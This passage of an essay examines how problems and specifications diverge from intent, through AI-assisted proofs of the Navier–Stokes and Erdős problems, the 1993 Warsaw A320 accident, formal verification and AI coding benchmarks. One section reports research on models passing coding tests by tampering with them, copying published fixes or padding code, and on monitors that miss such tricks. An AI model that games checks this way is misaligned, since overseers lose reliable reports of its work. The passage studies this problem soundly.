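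The paper's abstract does not mention a force. It describes a solution that "starts from rest" and reaches unbounded velocity. A specialist will infer the force at once, because a fluid at rest stays at rest unless a force acts on it. An outsider could easily conclude that the fluid broke down by itself. OpenAI's announcement, *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), is clearer because it mentions the smooth force and names C and D as the alternatives proved.

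### Whether it was the right problem

Fefferman told *Quanta Magazine*, "I was thrilled that the problem was solved" (*AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems*). The European Mathematical Society (2026) called the announcement a milestone in the history of mathematics.

Luis Silvestre, who works on such equations at the University of Chicago, was less satisfied. In *Did OpenAI solve the wrong Navier-Stokes problem?*, Howlett reports Silvestre's view that the Clay problem is settled but that "the most important problem is unsolved." According to Howlett, most experts think of the Navier–Stokes problem without the external force. They want to know whether a fluid can reach infinite speed through its own motion, and a proof that uses a precisely contrived outside force doesn't answer that question.

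Fefferman gives a similar reason for leaving out walls. Earlier researchers had found breakdowns in a frictionless fluid inside a cylinder, but the boundary might have caused them. Without a boundary, he says, "it's the fluid doing the crazy stuff." The same argument could apply to an outside force, but his problem allows one.

Diego Córdoba, who developed the forced approach with Luis Martínez-Zoroa, defends the use of a force on physical grounds, since every known fluid is subject to one. This is true, but uniform gravity, the most familiar example, doesn't change the motion of a constant-density fluid that fills all the available space, because the pressure can balance it exactly. The force has to stir the fluid, and OpenAI's does so in a very particular way.

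Howlett also writes that the language model "found and exploited a loophole" in the framing of the question. This is a little unfair. By OpenAI's account, its researchers assigned alternatives A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so the agents that succeeded were working on an option they had been given from Fefferman's official problem statement. Still, a problem that lets the solver choose among four statements is only as hard as the easiest of them.

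### Taking the force away

Later in September, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol showed in *Regularity of asymptotically axisymmetric solutions to the 3D Navier-Stokes equations* (2026) that starting from OpenAI's flow and gradually removing the force can't work.

Their theorem depends on the difference between smooth functions and *analytic* ones. A smooth function can be zero over some region and then rise from zero outside it. An analytic function equals its Taylor series near every point, so if it is zero throughout even a tiny ball, it has to be zero in the surrounding region too. The zero force and uniform gravity are both analytic.

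The core of OpenAI's vortex is perfectly symmetric around its axis, while the pulses in the surrounding ring are not. If the force were analytic, the flow would be analytic in space until it broke down. The flow's asymmetric part is zero in the core, so it would have to be zero in the ring too, leaving no pulses to cancel the infinite force. The theorem is that any flow with a symmetric core of this kind stays smooth if the force is analytic and the flow satisfies certain limits on its growth.

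Silvestre took this as essentially proving that the problem with a force was different from the one people wanted to solve. That seems right about OpenAI's method, but the theorem didn't show that A was true, since an unforced flow might break down in some other way.

On November 20, 2026, Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic published an AI-assisted proof of breakdown without a force, in infinite space and in the periodic case. It disproves A and B and proves C and D a second time, with *f* = 0.

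*Notes for a seminar on vortex layer cascades* (Laín-Sanclemente, 2026) explains the approach that grew out of Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's work and lists OpenAI among its users. In this approach, researchers build a flow from infinitely many layers, each much finer than the one before. The force introduces each layer, and the previous layer makes it grow. The equations for the layers are too hard to solve exactly, so researchers drop the small terms and absorb the error into the force. This isn't possible in an unforced proof. According to the mathematician Tao (2026), in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, Buckmaster and Alpöge instead computed an approximate solution that repeats itself at ever smaller scales, then proved that an exact solution lies close to it. Tao considers the general strategy clear but thinks the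 paper still needs a proper, professional write-up.

The Lean code runs to about 600,000 lines, but it assumes that a numerical profile with the required properties exists. *AI Helped Claim the 'Real' Navier-Stokes Proof* (Faisal, 2026) reported on November 21 that Buckmaster and Alpöge had not yet released the profile. They had published only its cryptographic hash, which will let others confirm that the file they eventually receive is the one used in November. At that point, outsiders could use Lean to confirm that unforced breakdown follows *if* the profile exists, but they had to rely on Buckmaster and Alpöge that it does. *Local Reynolds number criteria for the regularity of the three-dimensional Navier-Stokes equations* (Bouzekri, 2026), dated the same month, still describes the unforced alternatives as open.

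### Seven hundred Erdős problems

Fefferman could say what he thought of the proof, but Paul Erdős died in 1996. He left more than a thousand mathematical problems scattered through his papers, some of them stated in a single careless sentence. The mathematician Thomas Bloom collects them on a website that records which are open.

In December 2025 Google DeepMind ran an AI research agent called Aletheia on the 700 or so problems then marked open. The company's case study, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*, appeared in January 2026. An AI checker narrowed the agent's answers down to 212 candidates, and human mathematicians reached a clear verdict on 200 of them:

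| Verdict | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Technically correct, but not an answer to the intended question | 50 |
| Correct answer to the intended question | 13 |

About four in five of the 63 technically correct answers did not solve the intended problem. Of the 13 that did, eight had solutions already in the literature, and the other five seemed to be new.

The split in the table could arise even if only 50 of the 700 statements, or 7%, had an easy unintended reading. If the agent solved all 50 of those and 13 of the other 650, or 2%, the split would be exactly the same. Faulty statements are overrepresented among an AI's successes as long as most of the sound ones are too hard for it. Their share should fall as AI systems improve. An agent that solved half of the 650 sound problems would have 375 correct answers, and only 13% of them would be for the 50 faulty statements.

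Problem 124 on Bloom's list shows that Erdős's own statement of a problem can be flawed. It concerns sets of different whole numbers, all at least 3, for which the fractions 1/(*d* − 1), one for each number *d* in the set, add up to at least 1. The numbers 3, 4 and 7 qualify, because 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/6 = 1. The question is whether every sufficiently large whole number is a sum of powers of the chosen numbers, using each power at most once. For example, 100 = 81 + 3 + 16, where 81 and 3 are powers of 3, and 16 is a power of 4.

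As stated, this has a short solution. List all the powers in order, including a 1 for each chosen number, since *d*⁰ = 1:

1, 1, 1, 3, 4, 7, 9, 16, 27, 49, …

Let *m* be any power on the list after the initial 1s. For each *d*, the powers of *d* below *m* add up to at least (*m* − 1)/(*d* − 1). The fractions 1/(*d* − 1) add up to at least 1, so the powers below *m* for all the chosen numbers together add up to at least *m* − 1. So if these earlier powers can make every whole number up to their total, using *m* as well extends that range without a gap. The range starts with the 1s and keeps growing, so every positive whole number is such a sum.

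Tao has pointed out that Erdős stated the problem in three papers and, in two of them, omitted a condition that makes it much harder. In the harder version, the sums may not use the 1s, and the next few powers can also be excluded. The chosen numbers must then have no common factor. With 3, 4 and 7, the list now begins 3, 4, 7, 9, and no sum of numbers on it equals 5 or 6, so the argument fails at the start. In late 2025, the mathematician Boris Alexeev gave the easier version to Aristotle, a theorem-proving AI from the company Harmonic. It found a solution within hours, and Lean accepted the proof.

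The Lean code accurately states the easier version of the problem, which Erdős gave in two papers. An evaluator who compared the code with either paper would have found a perfect match, and only someone who knew the third paper would have had reason to doubt that the proof solved the intended problem.

### Deciding what counts as a theory

An evaluator can compare a proof with the statements Fefferman and Erdős wrote, but the Clay Institute's Yang–Mills problem is stated less precisely. Yang–Mills theories underlie modern physics' account of the strong nuclear force and other forces. The official description, by Arthur Jaffe and Edward Witten, asks for a proof that a nontrivial quantum theory of this kind exists in four dimensions and has a "mass gap", meaning roughly that its lightest particle has a mass above zero. Physicists have calculated with such theories for decades without a rigorous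 definition of one, so whoever judges a proof must decide what would qualify as such a theory.

Jaffe and Witten require the theory to satisfy axioms "at least as strong as" those in two works they cite, which leaves the exact list open. These axioms can't be enough, because theories of particles that don't interact satisfy them too. Jaffe and Witten therefore also expect the theory to agree with physics textbook calculations at very short distances. Agreement with a textbook calculation is a much looser standard than an inequality between *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* and *cⁿ*.

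OpenAI released a computer-checked proof of the existence half of the problem on October 26, 2026. The computer check could not settle whether the object in the proof deserves to be called quantum Yang–Mills theory, so five outside experts, including Douglas and Gross, examined that question. They accepted the proof in November in their report, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*.

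To accept the proof, the experts had to be satisfied that the axioms were strong enough and that the object was the interacting theory physicists mean, rather than something simpler that meets the same axioms. They also had to accept existence as a separate result, although Jaffe and Witten ask for existence and the mass gap together. Like the geometers in Lakatos's account of polyhedra, they had to finish stating the problem while judging the solution. A loophole is hard even to define in a problem like this, because the wording is too open for a proof to satisfy it exactly and still miss its purpose.

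### Loophole or solution

How hard a proof was to find is weak evidence of whether it exploits a loophole. Problem 124 had an easy solution, but so do many legitimate problems. OpenAI's proof is over 160 pages long and still didn't give Silvestre what he wanted.

It helps more to ask how the troublesome feature got into the statement. Erdős stated the condition in one paper and left it out of two others, which looks like a slip. Fefferman set the force *f* to zero in alternatives A and B and allowed a force in C and D, and he explained that the four alternatives were meant to give "reasonable leeway to solvers while retaining the heart of the problem." He evidently knew he was making the problem easier. He may have misjudged how much easier, or which part his colleagues regarded as the heart. Even so, a solver who uses leeway that the poser deliberately granted isn't cheating.

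An evaluator should also find out whether the solution depends on that feature. Deleting the 1s from problem 124 shows that its short solution depends on them. For Navier–Stokes, finding out required a new theorem by three specialists, Constantin, Ignatova and Vicol. Until they published it, the force might have been a convenience that more work could remove, and even an expert could reasonably have said that OpenAI's proof was most of the way to solving the intended problem.

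A solution can also be judged by whether anyone learns something from it. Nobody learned much about sums of powers from the easy version of problem 124. OpenAI's proof ruled out the first row of the table of possibilities, in which no flow ever breaks down, and specialists have found uses for it. Lei and Ren (2026), in *Finite-Time Blowup for Navier-Stokes with Smooth Forcing*, call it a major advance and spend more than 170 pages explaining only part of it. Bouzekri proved that any one of four conditions prevents a flow from breaking down, even with a force, and then used OpenAI's flow as a test case. Because that flow does break down, it must violate all four, and checking how it does so shows where the breakdown comes from. The proof legitimately solved the Clay problem and was valuable mathematics, but it left unanswered the question most experts cared about.

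### Who may say

Different people have authority over different parts of this verdict. Fefferman is the best witness to what he meant by C. The Clay Institute decides who gets its money, and its rules treat Navier–Stokes generously. For most of the prize problems, a counterexample that merely shows the problem needs rewording may earn only a small award, and the million stays on offer. For Navier–Stokes and P versus NP, the rules allow the full prize for an answer in either direction. (OpenAI doesn't intend to claim it.)

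Neither Fefferman nor the institute can decide what other mathematicians find important. Silvestre and his colleagues are the authorities on that, so an outsider has to ask them. The official problem alone won't show an outsider that most researchers leave out the force, but someone who listens only to the researchers may assume that the prize problem leaves it out too. Free Press Journal's *What Is The Navier-Stokes Problem* made this mistake, telling readers that the Clay Institute's prize specified the unforced version.

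There is still a good case for holding posers to the problem as they stated it. Solvers need a fixed target. OpenAI spent several million dollars on computing for Navier–Stokes, by its researcher Sébastien Bubeck's estimate, and few people would attempt a prize problem if the judges could revise it after seeing the answer. Posers may also be tempted to decide, once a machine has solved a problem, that it was never the interesting one. And mathematicians had 26 years to object publicly to C.

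The complaint about the force doesn't seem to be an excuse of that kind. Martínez-Zoroa, who had good reason to defend forced problems, agrees that most other groups were working without a force. They had been doing so since long before OpenAI announced anything. Holding Fefferman to his words means accepting that OpenAI met the terms of the prize. Mathematicians can still work on the unforced problem, and Buckmaster and Alpöge continued to do so.

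The simplest way to judge a proof against both the stated problem and the intended one is to give a separate verdict on each, as Silvestre did and as DeepMind's mathematicians did with their 63 correct answers. A judge limited to "solved" or "not solved" would have had to count 50 misread Erdős problems as successes or reject valid proofs as errors. People who pose problems can also do some of this in advance. Fefferman could have ranked his alternatives, for example by offering part of the prize for a breakdown with a force and the rest for one without. But he would have had to foresee in 2000 how much the force would matter, and the first proof that it mattered for OpenAI's method came 26 years later.

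## Requirements, specifications and tests in engineering

Engineers have studied in some detail how specifications go wrong, because a braking system built to the wrong specification can kill people. A proof of the wrong theorem, by contrast, may still be good mathematics, as OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof was.

### From a need to a test

Suppose a hospital wants its emergency department to see the sickest patients first. *Engineering Safety-Related Requirements for Software-Intensive Systems* would call this a goal, meaning a perceived need of somebody with a legitimate interest, written down informally. Engineers then make the goal more exact, and each step draws on different knowledge:

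1. A *requirement* describes what the system must do for the people who use it. Here, a screen must list the waiting patients with the most urgent at the top. Writing this takes somebody who knows how the department works and who will read the screen.
2. A specification describes the software's behavior exactly. Each patient's record contains an urgency from 1 (most urgent) to 5, and the software must put the records in order of that number. Writing this takes knowledge of software, and enough knowledge of the department to tell whether one number can represent urgency.
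3. A *test* gives the software a particular input and compares the output with the expected one. Patients with urgencies 3, 1 and 2 should come out as 1, 2 and 3. Anyone who understands the specification can write such tests, and a machine can run them.

Larger systems need more people at the start. For the software of a launch vehicle, *Testing Critical Software Practical Experiences* recommends that specialists in controls, mission analysis, guidance and navigation, and electronics take part while engineers define the requirements. The engineers begin with requirements for the whole vehicle and then determine which ones the software must meet.

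*Software requirements are they really a problem* describes a school of thought that once considered requirements correct by definition, whether they amounted to "do payroll" or described every subroutine. This view lost support as the industry gained experience. By 1987 the software engineer Frederick Brooks was calling "deciding precisely what to build" the hardest single part of building software.

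A mistake in an early step carries over into later ones. If software ranks patients by a single number that can't capture how urgent a case is, it can pass every test and still list the sickest patient halfway down the screen.

### A specification for sorting

A worse problem is that the hospital's specification requires only that the output be in order. An empty list meets that requirement because it contains no two items in the wrong order, so a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy the specification while leaving the screen blank.

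The specification must also require each item to appear exactly as many times in the output as in the input. Requiring only "the same items" is ambiguous. If the input is 3, 1, 3 and the output is 1, 3, every number in the input is also in the output, but one patient is missing.

For plain numbers, only one output meets these two conditions. If the input is 3, 1, 3, the output must be 1, 3, 3. An evaluator can check the conditions without knowing how the program sorts, but they leave several things unspecified that a hospital would care about.

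One gap in the specification is how to order patients with equal urgency. Suppose Ana and Ben both have urgency 2, and Ana has waited two hours while Ben has just arrived. Either order meets the specification. Programmers call a sort *stable* if it keeps equal items in their original order. If the list starts in order of arrival, a stable sort puts Ana first, but an unstable one could put Ben ahead of her, and then the next patient with urgency 2 too. A nurse would think of this problem immediately, whereas a programmer knows the word "stable" but may not know that it matters here.

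The specification also doesn't limit running time. A program could meet it by trying every possible order of the patients until it found one that was sorted. With 20 patients there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ orders, so at a billion a second the search could take 77 years. Nor does the specification limit memory, so a program that makes thousands of copies of the list also meets it, unless the computer runs out of memory.

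No sensible programmer would write the 77-year version. People get by with incomplete specifications because they can rely on the reader to fill the gaps with common sense and knowledge of the trade. An evaluator who compares the program only with the written specification can't count on those gaps being filled.

Some gaps are common enough that a checklist can find them. The first two questions in *Checklist for Safety Critical Systems*, by Jaffe, Leveson and colleagues, are whether the specification covers out-of-range values for every input and whether it covers an expected input that never arrives. Anyone could ask these about the hospital's screen and discover that nobody had decided what to do with a patient who has no urgency number yet, but deciding where that patient belongs requires knowing emergency medicine.

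### The landing in Warsaw

On September 14, 1993, Lufthansa Flight 2904 ran off the end of a runway in Warsaw, killing one of the pilots and a passenger. The *Report on the Accident to Airbus A320-211 Aircraft in Warsaw* (1994), by Poland's Main Commission Aircraft Accident Investigation, states that the aircraft was in working order.

An A320 slows down in three ways. Panels on the wings called ground spoilers rise to destroy the lift, which puts the aircraft's weight on its wheels. Thrust reversers redirect air from the engines forward. The wheels also have brakes. Spoilers or reversers that deployed fully in flight could cause a disaster, so the aircraft's computers blocked them until sensors indicated that it was on the ground:

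- The spoilers needed either a load of at least 6,300 kg on each of the two main landing gears, enough to compress the shock absorbers, or a wheel speed above 72 knots on both.
- The reversers needed compressed shock absorbers on both main gears.

Another aircraft had reported windshear, a sudden change in the wind, so the crew approached about 20 knots faster than normal, as Lufthansa's manual allowed. A storm front was passing over the airport, and by touchdown the aircraft had a tailwind of 18 knots, above the limit of 10. The pilot banked slightly to the right to counter a crosswind, so the right gear touched down first.

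| Seconds after first contact | Meters from start of runway | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 770 | Right main gear touches down |
| 3 | 1,028 | Nose gear touches down |
| 4 | 1,113 | Crew select full reverse thrust |
| 9 | 1,525 | Left shock absorber compresses, releasing spoilers and reversers |
| 11 | 1,680 | Spoilers are fully up |
| 14 | 1,900 | Reversers reach full effect |
| 31 | 2,800 | Aircraft leaves the runway at 72 knots |
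| 34 | 2,890 | Aircraft hits an embankment |

For nine seconds the aircraft rolled along the runway without meeting the conditions for being on the ground. At around 150 knots, the wings still carried much of its 59 tonnes, and too little of the remaining weight pressed on the left landing gear. The wheel-speed condition could have released the spoilers, but there was water on the runway and three of the four main tires were badly worn, so the wheels probably slid over the water instead of spinning up. The crew could not override the lock.

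The logic met its specification, so an evaluator who tested it against that specification would have passed it. The mistake was in the specification, which treated two heavily loaded landing gears, or two sets of fast-spinning wheels, as equivalent to the aircraft being on the ground. An aircraft on the ground usually meets at least one of these conditions. To foresee a landing in which it met neither, someone had to know how pilots handle crosswinds, how much lift remains at high speed and how tires behave on water. A programmer could write the logic correctly without knowing any of this.

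A rough calculation suggests that the delay mattered. The aircraft touched down at about 87 meters per second, and its average deceleration once braking began was about 2.1 meters per second squared. Braking at that rate from first contact would have taken

87² / (2 × 2.1) ≈ 1,800 meters

and stopped the aircraft about 230 meters before the end of the runway. This is optimistic, because spoilers and reversers take a few seconds to work fully and brakes are weaker while the wings still carry weight.

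Still, the Main Commission named the crew's decisions as the cause of the accident. The crew could have seen the tailwind on their instruments and broken off the landing. The commission added that the aircraft's design limited the braking available to them, and it recommended that the manufacturer look into an emergency override. However, a crew could use an override by mistake in the air. Counting one loaded gear as "on the ground" would likewise reduce the risk of braking being blocked after touchdown but increase the risk of it being allowed in the air.

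Even describing the logic correctly was difficult. The commission's technical section says that the 72-knot condition doesn't apply to the wheel brakes, which become available at a fraction of a computer-calculated reference speed, but its account of the flight says that the brakes did depend on 72 knots. Ladkin's *Airbus A320 Braking as Predicate-Action Diagrams*, written after the accident, translated the flight manual's description of the brakes into a formal notation, which helped to expose ambiguities and omissions in the manual.

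### Errors in two spacecraft

Warsaw is a single accident, and people often retell it because the specification played a part. Lutz (1993) studied the question more systematically in *Analyzing software requirements errors in safety-critical, embedded systems*, using errors that engineers found while testing the software of two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. Voyager had 87 safety-related errors and Galileo had 122, meaning errors whose effects could have been significant or catastrophic.

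Lutz asked what was wrong with the program, what human mistake caused it, and then what flaw in the process made that mistake likely. About half of the faults (52% on Voyager and 47% on Galileo) were functions that were present but behaved incorrectly. The others were missing operations, wrong values in a condition or limit, and mismatches between the software and other parts of the spacecraft. Wrong values, the same kind of fault as Warsaw's 6,300 kg, were especially likely to be safety-related (73%).

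The mismatches came overwhelmingly from poor communication between teams, often between the programmers and the systems engineers. The other faults arose mainly because people had failed to recognize or understand a requirement, and in nearly half of those cases a requirement was missing. Errors that didn't affect safety came more often from the later design phase. So the most dangerous errors tended to arise before there was a program to verify.

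NASA (2013) describes a review of 130 root causes that traced most of them to poor understanding of a function or interface rather than coding errors. NASA (2023) compiled 55 major software failures in aerospace and attributed 40% of the errors to missing code, a category that includes missing requirements and unanticipated situations. *AutoReq* (2017) mentions an aerospace project in which 49% of the requirements errors were incorrect facts about the system's operating environment.

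These percentages can't be averaged, because each is a share of something different. They may also be too high, because almost any failure can look like a missing requirement after an accident. Somebody can always name a requirement that would have prevented it. Lutz's study is less open to this objection than the list of 55 failures, because it covers errors found in testing, including minor ones, and found that the minor ones had a different pattern.

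Not all failures come from bad specifications. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. Investigators quoted in Dr. Dobb's said that a specification existed for the interface between its software systems, but engineers hadn't used it properly when they developed and tested the ground software. Ordinary verification could have caught the mistake.

Tests written from a requirements document can't reveal requirements the document leaves out, however many tests pass. Tests written from the code have the same weakness, because code for an unstated requirement probably doesn't exist. Someone has to notice that a requirement is missing, which usually requires knowing what should be there.

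### What a proof about software leaves open

Formal verification replaces tests with a proof that the program meets its specification for every input. It would not have helped in Warsaw, where the program already met its specification.

The AI-written compression library in Lean has a strong theorem that still leaves much uncovered. The theorem says that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, but it covers the decompressor only when the data comes from the library's own compressor. A web browser decompresses data from strangers. If a damaged or malicious file made the decompressor fill the computer's memory, the theorem would still be true. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that other programs can open the compressed files, although the tests the library passed provide some evidence that they can.

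A better theorem would be that the decompressor returns the right file or reports an error for *every* input. To state it, someone would have to write the rules of the file format in Lean, which takes detailed knowledge of the format.

A proof may also rest on an assumption that stops being true. The Ariane 5 rocket, which failed on its first flight in 1996, reused software from Ariane 4. *Software Assumptions Failure Tolerance* (2016) explains that the old code assumed the rocket's horizontal velocity would fit into a short integer, a format that typically stores numbers up to 32,767. Ariane 4's velocity value fit, but Ariane 5's was too large, and the code contained no record of the assumption for anyone to check. A proof that the software worked for all values up to 32,767 would still have been valid, but it would not have covered Ariane 5's larger values.

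Researchers have found such problems in verified software too. *Specifying Paxos for System Builders* (2026) reports that in 2017 Fonseca and colleagues found over a dozen bugs in IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, three verified systems for keeping data consistent across several computers. It argues that the bugs were in those projects' formal specifications and proofs rather than in the original protocols, the rules by which the computers exchange messages.

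The objection holds for the protocols, but users run programs that implement them. A proof about such a program has to assume something about the network, the disk and the code that connects the program to them. If the proof assumes that the disk never loses a saved record, but the connecting code sometimes does, users can lose data even though every step of the proof is correct. Formal verification is still useful despite the dozen or so bugs in these three complicated systems, but the assumptions are a sensible place to look for bugs.

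More proofs won't necessarily help. De Moura reports that two separate tools missed an inconsistency in an earlier verification of the Rabia protocol before Veil, a Lean-based tool, found it.

AI systems can now write both specifications and proofs. *Specula* (2026) describes a tool that writes a formal model of a system's code and then runs a *model checker*, which explores the states the model can reach and looks for one that breaks a rule. The tool found 249 bugs in 48 systems, 207 of them new. Its makers had reported 89 to the developers, who confirmed 68 and fixed 24. So a specification can be useful for finding faults even if it is incomplete.

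But over 99% of Specula's rules were *safety properties*, which say that something bad never happens, such as two computers recording different balances for one account. A system that never answers any request can satisfy all its safety properties, because it does nothing that could break them. To rule out such a system, somebody has to add rules saying that certain good things must eventually happen. *VerusEval* (2026) doesn't judge AI-written specifications only by whether a verifier accepts them, which makes sense because a weak specification is easier to satisfy than a good one.

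### Is specifying as hard as programming?

Wentworth argues that stating in a formal language what a program should do usually takes about as much work as writing the program. He considers this the basic reason nobody uses formal verification.

"Nobody" is too strong, because Amazon has used Lean to verify part of Cedar, its language for access rules, and Microsoft verifies its main cryptographic library with Lean. De Moura says that one central proof for Cedar took 18 person-days. Writing proofs, like writing specifications, has taken a lot of work. *S-Bus* (2026) puts the proof work on IronFleet at more than 10 person-years and says that Verdi's proof of one protocol needed over 90 *invariants*, facts that must stay true at every step. AI has greatly reduced the work of writing proofs. In another of de Moura's examples, ten AI agents built a small programming language with 52 machine-checked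 theorems in a weekend.

The specification can also be much shorter than the program. Two conditions specify a sorting program, apart from its handling of ties, its speed and its memory use, while a fast sorting program takes dozens of lines. Similarly, De Moura's three-line program specified 70 lines of optimized code and proof. In both cases people know exactly what they want the program to do, and the difficulty is making it fast.

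Much of a payroll program, by contrast, consists of tax bands, overtime rules and exceptions for particular kinds of worker. A faithful specification has to contain every one of them, so it will be about as long as the program. Wentworth's claim seems roughly right for payroll software and the many business programs that resemble it.

The length of a specification is a poor measure of how hard it is to write, though. The Warsaw conditions fit into two sentences, but writing better ones would have taken knowledge of aerodynamics, tires and piloting. Wentworth adds that he often doesn't understand what he wants well enough to formalize it. An AI that writes the code and the proof would not solve that problem.

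### Tests that stand in for intent

Most AI-written code comes with tests but no proof. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), by the Qwen Team, which develops Alibaba's AI models, argues that every such check is a proxy for what people want. Nobody can measure intent directly, and people often can't state all their expectations until they see a result that violates one. Training makes the problem worse, because a model rewarded for passing a check learns to pass it, including in ways its designers never wanted.

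The team's coding tasks come from repairs that programmers have already made to real software. An automated process separates each fix from its tests and restores the broken version. The tests must fail on the broken version and pass on the repaired one. This guarantees that the tests detect some difference between the two versions, but not that they check what the instructions ask for. In some tasks, the instructions were a few words long or referred to a private chat. In others, the tests checked something unrelated to the task or required the output to contain a spelling mistake.

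The researchers built an AI judge to find such tasks. It scored above 90 out of 100 at telling whether the instructions were clear, but only 75 to 81 at telling whether the tests matched them, on a measure that penalizes both misses and false alarms. Tasks that no attempt had solved were much more often faulty than tasks that were often solved. A low benchmark score can therefore mean that the tests are bad, as auditors of mathematical benchmarks also found. *Before the Rollout Ends* (2026) cites several other studies in which coding tests accepted wrong solutions or rejected right ones.

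Models also passed tests by looking up the original fix, tampering with the tests or writing code that fitted only the tests they could see. The team trained one model normally and penalized another whenever a monitor caught it looking for such shortcuts. On a widely used benchmark called SWE-bench Verified, the results were:

| Training | Passed without a flagged shortcut | Passed with one | All passes |
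|---|---|---|---|
| Without monitor | 36.49% | 41.35% | 77.84% |
| With monitor | 64.98% | 0.70% | 65.68% |

Anyone who looked only at the tests would have picked the first model, although it solved far fewer tasks without shortcuts. The monitor is also a proxy. It defined what counted as a shortcut, and the second model had learned to avoid setting it off, so the 0.70% doesn't include tricks that the monitor can't detect. The researchers kept adding new tricks to the monitor's list during training.

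What counts as cheating also depends on the intended problem. Copying the published fix defeats the purpose of a benchmark meant to measure programming ability, but it might satisfy a customer who only wants the bug fixed.

*The Verification Horizon* concludes that checking solutions has become harder than producing them. But only producing a candidate has become easy, whereas the checking is supposed to be reliable. Producing a program that does what its users want can't be easier than producing one that merely might. The paper's other main claim, that no fixed check stays effective as models improve, is convincing for checks that leave something out but doesn't apply to a complete criterion. No program can meet both conditions for sorting numbers without sorting them, provided it can't interfere with the checker.

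Adding conditions doesn't always close the gaps. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) gives AI agents a series of tasks on the same code, and most of its checks cover earlier behavior as well as new behavior. For tasks about speed, the score is

*r* = *c* × *v*

where *c* is 1 if the outputs are correct and *v* is 1 if the program has become faster than a set threshold, and each is otherwise 0. The speedup is a geometric mean over several functions, in which no function counts as less than 1. Suppose an agent makes one function nine times faster and another ten times slower. The second counts as 1, so the result is √(9 × 1) = 3, and the agent passes if the threshold is below 3. Somebody who mostly uses the second function now has a much worse program.

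In an online discussion of *The Verification Horizon*, a commenter who appears to be one of its authors suggested that a model that games a check exposes some part of people's intent that they "had never managed to articulate." Lakatos's pupils learned what they meant by "polyhedron" in much the same way. People can learn from the gaming only if somebody notices it and knows why it is unacceptable.

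### What people learn from use

Prototypes let people use knowledge that they would never have thought to write down. A nurse who can't read a specification can look at a prototype of the hospital's screen. She would object at once to seeing Ben above Ana, and she might also ask how the screen shows a patient whose condition has got worse.

In *Ongoing Requirements Discovery in High-Integrity Systems*, Lutz and Mikulski (2004) write that spacecraft engineers keep discovering requirements after a system is in use. In *Resolving Requirements Discovery in Testing and Operations*, Lutz and Mikulski examined anomaly reports and found that many involved a new requirement or new knowledge about an old one. Engineers can therefore find that a specification was incomplete even after the system has passed every check against it.

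Trying a product out also makes a check harder to fool. When the Qwen Team trained models to build web pages, an AI judge that saw only the code and screenshots gave higher scores to longer code, and the models learned to pad their code. A second judge clicked buttons and filled in forms in a live browser. Models trained with that judge did better on tests, and their code did not keep getting longer.

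The team also studied about 125,000 sessions in which senior software engineers at its company worked with a coding assistant. Of the messages engineers sent after their opening requests, 76.6% were neutral about the previous result, 20.0% were negative and 3.5% were positive. Faulty execution accounted for 56.6% of the complaints, and misunderstanding what the engineer wanted for 21.1%. Tests based on the assistant's understanding of the task could not have caught those misunderstandings.

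The paper calls users the most faithful judges, but they can report only what they notice. An engineer who moves on to the next request may be satisfied or may have missed a security hole, and the data look neutral in either case. These users were also experts in the work they were judging, so the figures can't show how well non-experts would judge it.

Faults that appear only in rare conditions are the hardest for users to discover. The A320 that crashed in Warsaw had made 6,721 flights, and the conditions it required for braking had presumably been good enough for nearly all of them. Waiting for users to find a rare fault is reasonable for a hospital screen that someone can correct the same afternoon, but for an aircraft, someone has to anticipate the combination of a wet runway, a crosswind and a fast landing before it happens.

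## Judging without expertise of one's own

Unlike the Qwen Team's engineers, most people who ask an AI about a rash or a lease don't know the subject. They may leave out something the AI needs to know, so that it solves a different problem from theirs, or they may describe the problem well and then accept a bad answer.

### What people leave out

The largest study of this is *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, a randomized experiment by Bean and colleagues (2025). They gave 1,298 people in the UK medical scenarios written by doctors. Participants had to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and choose what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three chatbots (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and a control group used whatever they normally would, usually a search engine.

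| Who or what answered | Named a relevant condition |
|---|---|
| Chatbot given the full scenario | 95% |
| Chatbot at some point in a conversation with a participant | 66–73% |
| Participant with a chatbot, in the final answer | Under 35% |
| Participant without a chatbot | 47% |

The first drop, from 95% to around 70%, happened during the conversations. The researchers read 30 of them closely, and in 16 the participant's first message contained only part of the necessary information. The second drop happened after the chatbot had already mentioned a relevant condition. Chatbots suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, and about 34% of these were right. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 39% were right, so participants did only slightly better than they would have by picking at random from the chatbot's suggestions.

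In this experiment, failing to recognize a good answer hurt results somewhat more than failing to state the problem. This comparison is rough, because the chatbots sometimes misunderstood people who had given them all the relevant details. The models also date from 2024, and participants were acting out someone else's illness, so they couldn't notice things the scenario left out, as a person with a real headache can.

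Studies of beginning programmers isolate the first kind of failure because a computer checks the solutions. *Substance Beats Style* (Lucchetti, Wu and colleagues, 2024) analyzed 1,749 prompts by 80 students who had taken one programming course. Each student saw a few examples of what a program should do and described the program in words. A model then wrote the program, and the computer tested it.

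One task was to calculate a grocery bill. Six cartons of eggs at $0.99, one milk at $1.49 and two loaves at $3.50 come to $14.43, and adding 7% tax gives 15.4401. The expected answer was 15.44. One student described the multiplication and the tax correctly but forgot to mention rounding, so the program failed. It passed after the student added a sentence about decimal places.

Teachers listed the facts that each task required. When a student's last prompt contained all of them, it succeeded 86% of the time, compared with 40% when at least one was missing. Replacing the students' informal vocabulary with correct technical terms produced no reliable improvement. Students who went round in circles, getting the same wrong result again after changing the prompt, mostly reworded what they had already written. They knew that the program was wrong, and they had the right outputs in front of them,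 but they couldn't tell what they had failed to say. (A current model would probably guess that a bill needs rounding. It can't guess facts that only the user knows.)

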